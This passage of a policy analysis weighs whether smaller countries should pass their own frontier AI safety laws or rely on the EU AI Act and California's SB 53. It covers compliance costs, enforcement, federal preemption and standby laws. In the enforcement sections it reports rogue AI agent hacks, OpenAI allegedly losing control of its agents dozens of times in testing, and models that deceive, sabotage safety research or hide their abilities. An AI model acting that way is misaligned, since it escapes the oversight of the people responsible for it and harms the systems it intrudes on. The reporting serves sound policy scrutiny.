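Large technology companies sometimes carry out threats to withdraw over a local law. Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, required the largest platforms to negotiate payments to news publishers. Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August, before the law took effect. Google had also threatened to remove news, but in November it agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year and kept news in its search results.

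Canada had modelled its law on Australia's 2021 law. Meta had blocked news in Australia too, but restored it about a week later, after the government agreed to amend the bill. Copying Australia's approach did not make the Canadian law cheap for Meta, because payments to Australian publishers would not count toward what it owed Canadian ones. If more countries had copied the law, Meta's total payments would have kept growing, so it had a reason to resist early.

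A safety rule is different because a developer that has already tested a model for the EU can give Canada the same results at little extra cost. Withdrawing from Canada would also cost a frontier developer more than removing news cost Meta. Meta could keep its Canadian users and advertisers, whereas a developer that refused to comply with a model law might have to stop selling its main product there.

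A developer could still withhold one model or feature, particularly in a small market. The risk is greatest when a duty requires new work or payments in each country. Australia's copyright plans come close to imposing such a duty. Piper Alderman reports that the parliamentary committee wants companies that train models in Australia to pay for the Australian content they use. But a company could avoid that duty by training elsewhere and still sell its models to Australians.

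### How closely to copy

A government could copy SB 53 word for word and treat compliance with California's law as full compliance with its own. Developers would have almost nothing new to do, but the government would receive no reports and residents would get no extra protection. A local law that differs more from SB 53 can achieve more, but developers have to do more work to comply.

Notice and enforcement are partial exceptions because they can add something even if the local standards are identical. An incident report is more useful to a government that receives it, and a duty to follow a safety framework is more effective if a local authority can punish a breach. New York's rule on copies of federal reports shows that notice can require little extra work.

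But an exact copy also repeats the original's gaps, such as California's narrow definition of an incident. A country that wants reports of events like the Medicare intrusion needs a broader definition. The extra cost should be low if the reporting duty covers only unauthorised access to local systems and requires only a brief notice.

Before copying a duty that takes more work, a smaller jurisdiction should ask whether its own version would produce new information. A second audit of the same framework probably wouldn't, unless the jurisdiction has reason to distrust the first. It could instead accept the foreign audit and reserve the right to question the auditor.

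The work also adds up across jurisdictions. Suppose, for illustration, that an audit takes 2,000 hours of a developer's staff time and a notice takes five. If 30 jurisdictions each require their own audit, the developer spends 60,000 hours a year on them. Thirty notices take at most 150 hours, and far fewer if every authority accepts the same form. Each government might reasonably consider its own audit manageable, even if the audits together took many safety staff away from other work. Governments could avoid much of this duplication by accepting one another's audits, but California, New York and Illinois have so far provided only for recognising federal rules.

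## What happens if the larger market's rules weaken

A country that relies on Brussels or Sacramento for model safety also relies on future decisions there, in which it has no vote. California's Governor Newsom, for example, vetoed a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, before he signed SB 53. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers the retreat to a narrower law a mistake.

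A smaller jurisdiction that relies on a larger market's rules can lose their protection in four ways. Legislators can repeal or delay the rules, regulators can fail to enforce them, a higher level of government can override them, and developers can keep their models out of the larger market. By December 2026, the EU's and California's model rules were still in force, but neither had led to a known penalty against a frontier developer.

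### Repeal and delay

The EU has delayed much of the AI Act, but not its rules for general-purpose models. Its July 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The amendments also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.

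The delay still shows how hard it is to predict what another legislature will do. In 2025, Mia Hoffman of Georgetown University noticed a shift in Brussels towards competitiveness but said the EU was not looking to postpone laws like the AI Act, according to TechTarget's *U.S. could feel effects of EU AI Act as companies comply*. The EU later delayed the Act's high-risk rules. A small country's officials are unlikely to be better at predicting whether the model rules will survive the next round of amendments.

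The EU is also under pressure from the United States. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price" after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law. The Commission could make concessions on the AI Act to protect trade in other sectors.

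Rules can also weaken without a repeal. The Commission can raise the 10^25 threshold by itself, which could free some developers from the stricter duties. In California, much depends on how officials apply SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that early choices, such as how detailed a safety framework must be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape the state's approach for years. A foreign government that would notice a repeal may not notice that an agency has started to accept vaguer frameworks.

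### The Commission's enforcement record

At the end of July 2026, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their models' hacking incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission could not yet fine either company, but both companies knew it would be able to within days.

The first formal requests for information followed in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler, who represents model providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways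 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and says the AI Office had been very cooperative until then.

In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen publicly confirmed that the AI Office had sent safety requests. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic because the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents.

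The Commission then asked both companies for more information. Its questions included how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed in response, and what they could say about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, with measures ranging from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

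No fine or corrective order against a model developer had become public by early December. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and investigations normally begin with questions. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". If she is right, other governments will soon have a better idea of how useful the EU's rules are to them.

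### California's enforcement record

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 makes such a breach illegal. OpenAI disputes the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

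OpenAI had classed the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

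Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous. OpenAI's position also depends on indirect tests, since the company has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. A court might still accept OpenAI's reading. SB 53 lets each company write its own framework, so whether a company has broken the law can depend on an unclear sentence in that framework.

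The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it appears to have taken no public action under SB 53 over the model. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that SB 53 gives no private right to sue for violations of its safety duties, so neither the Midas Project nor a foreign government can bring the case itself.

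California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after the attack on Hugging Face, but under older and more general laws than SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

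According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

The complaint also mentions the intrusions into Australian government websites. Australia may therefore benefit from a case it did not bring and cannot direct. The lawsuit suggests that some protection would remain if California lost SB 53, since the state's general laws would still apply. But those laws do not require developers to publish safety frameworks or send regular reports, so officials may learn of a problem only after something has gone wrong.

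### Federal attempts to override state laws

The US Congress can override California's laws, whereas the EU has no legislature above it. The Trump administration and its allies have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. The dates in the table come mainly from two Broadband Breakfast articles, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

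| Date | Attempt | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, as part of a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order that creates a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denies some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | In force, but it does not itself cancel any state law |
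| March 2026 | A White House plan for Congress to override state laws it considers too burdensome | Congress has not enacted it |
| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a bill that would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | One of its two sponsors is rewriting it |

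The March plan was the most direct threat to model rules. *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that under the plan, states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", though they could still enforce general laws against fraud and protect consumers and children. California could therefore have lost SB 53 and still sued OpenAI for unfair competition.

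An override does not always reduce people's protection. In June, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors published a draft that would have frozen state rules on AI development for three years but required large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every six months. Developers could have been fined up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Those duties would have been stricter than SB 53's but would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

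The November elections made a broad override less likely. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and on 19 November the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. The president can also veto a bill, so the new majority cannot easily settle the question on its own.

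Someone would still have to decide which state laws count as more protective. A law that requires faster incident reports but no audits could be stronger in one respect and weaker in another. If Congress doesn't settle this clearly, developers and states may spend years arguing about it in court.

The White House also has a voluntary alternative. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. NPR notes that the accord is nonbinding. It doesn't cancel SB 53, but if Congress replaced state laws with such promises, nobody could fine a company for breaking them.

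The risk of a federal override is a poor reason for a US state to pass its own law. If Congress barred states from regulating model developers, New York and Illinois would lose their laws along with California, but an Australian law would remain in force.

### Models that never reach the larger market

If a developer keeps a model off the EU market but sells it in Australia, Australians use a product that no one had to assess under EU law. Hoffman expected EU protections to reach Americans because developers would probably release the same models in both places. That assumption would not hold for a model kept off the EU market.

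GovAI's release data, which run to May 2026, show little sign of this. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, warned in December that some services might withdraw from US states with difficult rules. He was speaking mainly of costs to smaller businesses, which have less money to adapt than frontier developers do.

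SB 53 would partly fill the gap, because it would still apply to a Californian developer that avoided the EU. But it would not replace the EU's requirement that the developer evaluate its model.

### A local law as insurance

The basic formula for a local law's value assumed the larger market's rules would last. Let *q* be the chance that they lapse, and suppose a lapse would end all the protection they give people elsewhere. The expected share of protection available without a local law then falls from *r* to (1 − *q*) × *r*.

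In the earlier example, with *r* = 0.9, preventable harm worth 100 units a year and an 80 percent chance of obedience, the local law's extra protection was worth 8 units. A 30 percent chance of a lapse lowers *r* from 0.9 to 0.63 and raises the value of that protection to 0.37 × 100 × 0.8 = 29.6 units.

But developers may be less willing to obey a small country once the larger market's law is gone. While the EU requires a safety evaluation, sending the results to Canberra takes little extra work. If the EU requirement lapsed, Australia would have to make the developer do the evaluation, with much smaller penalties than the EU's. The table shows how much this matters.

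| Chance that developers obey the local law (*e*) | Value while the larger law lasts | Value after it lapses | Expected value if *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 throughout | 8 | 80 | 29.6 |
| 0.8 at first, 0.3 after a lapse | 8 | 30 | 14.6 |
| 0.3 throughout | 3 | 30 | 11.1 |

In all three cases, the possibility of a lapse raises the local law's value above the original 8 units. But most of the gain disappears if developers stop taking the country seriously when it enforces the law alone, so the law works as insurance only if the government can enforce it without help from Brussels or California.

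On the earlier assumptions, the cost *C* also rises, from 9 to 22.5 units, because after a lapse the local law would require work that developers no longer do for anyone else. If developers comply at the same rates as before, the law's value before counting *N* (notice, enforcement and influence) rises from −1 to 7.1. At the lower compliance rates, the extra protection is worth less than 22.5 units. This comparison somewhat overstates the cost, since developers that ignore the law do not pay to follow it.

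A smaller jurisdiction's own rules should be most reliable as a backup for cheap duties such as incident notices, which even a small regulator can probably enforce. If the larger market's rules lapsed, protection would probably fade gradually, since developers would already have the staff and testing tools and might keep using them for a while.

A follower that relies on both the EU and California already has some backup if one regime lapses. Suppose each has a 30 percent chance of lapsing and either could provide the full 90 percent of the protection alone. If the two risks were independent, there would be only a 9 percent chance of both lapsing, and the local law's extra protection would be worth about 14.5 units instead of 29.6. However, the EU's rules cover more than California's, and the risks are probably not independent because the same US administration has put pressure on both regimes.

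Nobody can estimate *q* with much confidence, and it differs between duties, since a legislature might drop audits and keep incident reports. A government that relies entirely on foreign rules is in effect assuming that *q* is low. It should at least know what it would do if those rules weakened, because writing a law can take years, as the UK's experience shows.

### Stricter rules and limits on exports

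The larger market may also tighten its rules. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted stricter cybersecurity requirements and a duty to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The Medicare case suggests that Australians could benefit from such a change.

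Stricter rules in California could also leave customers elsewhere with fewer suppliers or slower releases. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI software company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might protect established developers from smaller competitors, although he accepted that they might be necessary. A local law can't prevent this, because it can add duties but can't remove the ones California imposes.

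Export restrictions are a more serious risk for a country that depends on American models. US export rules govern access abroad to models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to a legal commentary on Australia's AI plans published by Mondaq. The US could restrict or withdraw that access, and the affected country would have little recourse. The September request to keep new models from the UK's AI Security Institute concerned testing rather than sales, but it showed how quickly Washington can interrupt access.

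A local AI model law could require developers to warn customers before they withdraw a service, or to help them move their data elsewhere. These duties would reduce the disruption, but a developer that must choose between US export law and an Australian statute will almost certainly obey the US law. To keep access to advanced models, a government would have to negotiate with Washington, find other suppliers or build its own capacity. A demanding local law could even give developers another reason to leave a small market.

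### Laws that wait for a foreign lapse

A government that does not want to add a second set of rules now could pass a standby law that would take effect only if the larger market's rules lapsed. Parliament would settle the duties and penalties in advance, so the country would not have to draft them from scratch during a crisis. Developers would face no extra paperwork before the law took effect.

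On the same invented figures, a standby law is better than a permanent one only if *N* is worth less than 1 unit a year. While the larger market's law lasts, a permanent local law provides 8 units of extra protection and the benefits in *N*, but costs 9 units. A standby law avoids that loss of 1 unit but gives up *N*. Even this assumes that the standby law costs nothing until it is triggered and works at full strength from that day.

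Neither assumption is realistic. A regulator can't quickly learn to read a developer's safety tests, and the country would have no earlier incident reports to learn from. If the government pays a small team to prepare, it loses part of the saving. If it does not, developers may see that no one is ready to enforce the law, and *e* will be low when the country needs the law most.

The trigger for a fallback law is also hard to write, because weak enforcement is harder to recognise than repeal. A law that took effect whenever the EU delayed "the AI Act" would have started in July 2026, even though the delay did not affect the model rules. A law that required full repeal would not take effect if the Commission kept its powers but stopped using them.

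Parliament could instead list the duties that matter and let a minister, after independent advice, activate the local version when one of them disappears from the larger market's rules. The minister might hesitate if the US government was threatening tariffs at the time. An automatic trigger would make it harder to give in to such pressure, but a technical change that hardly affects anyone's safety could also set it off. A short delay before the duties start, during which parliament could cancel them, would reduce that risk.

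A country doesn't have to treat every duty alike. It could require incident notices immediately, since they take little effort and it doesn't receive them under foreign laws, and leave its requirement for independent evaluations inactive while the EU still requires them. The regulator would already know the developers and have some experience from handling the notices if it had to take on the other duties.
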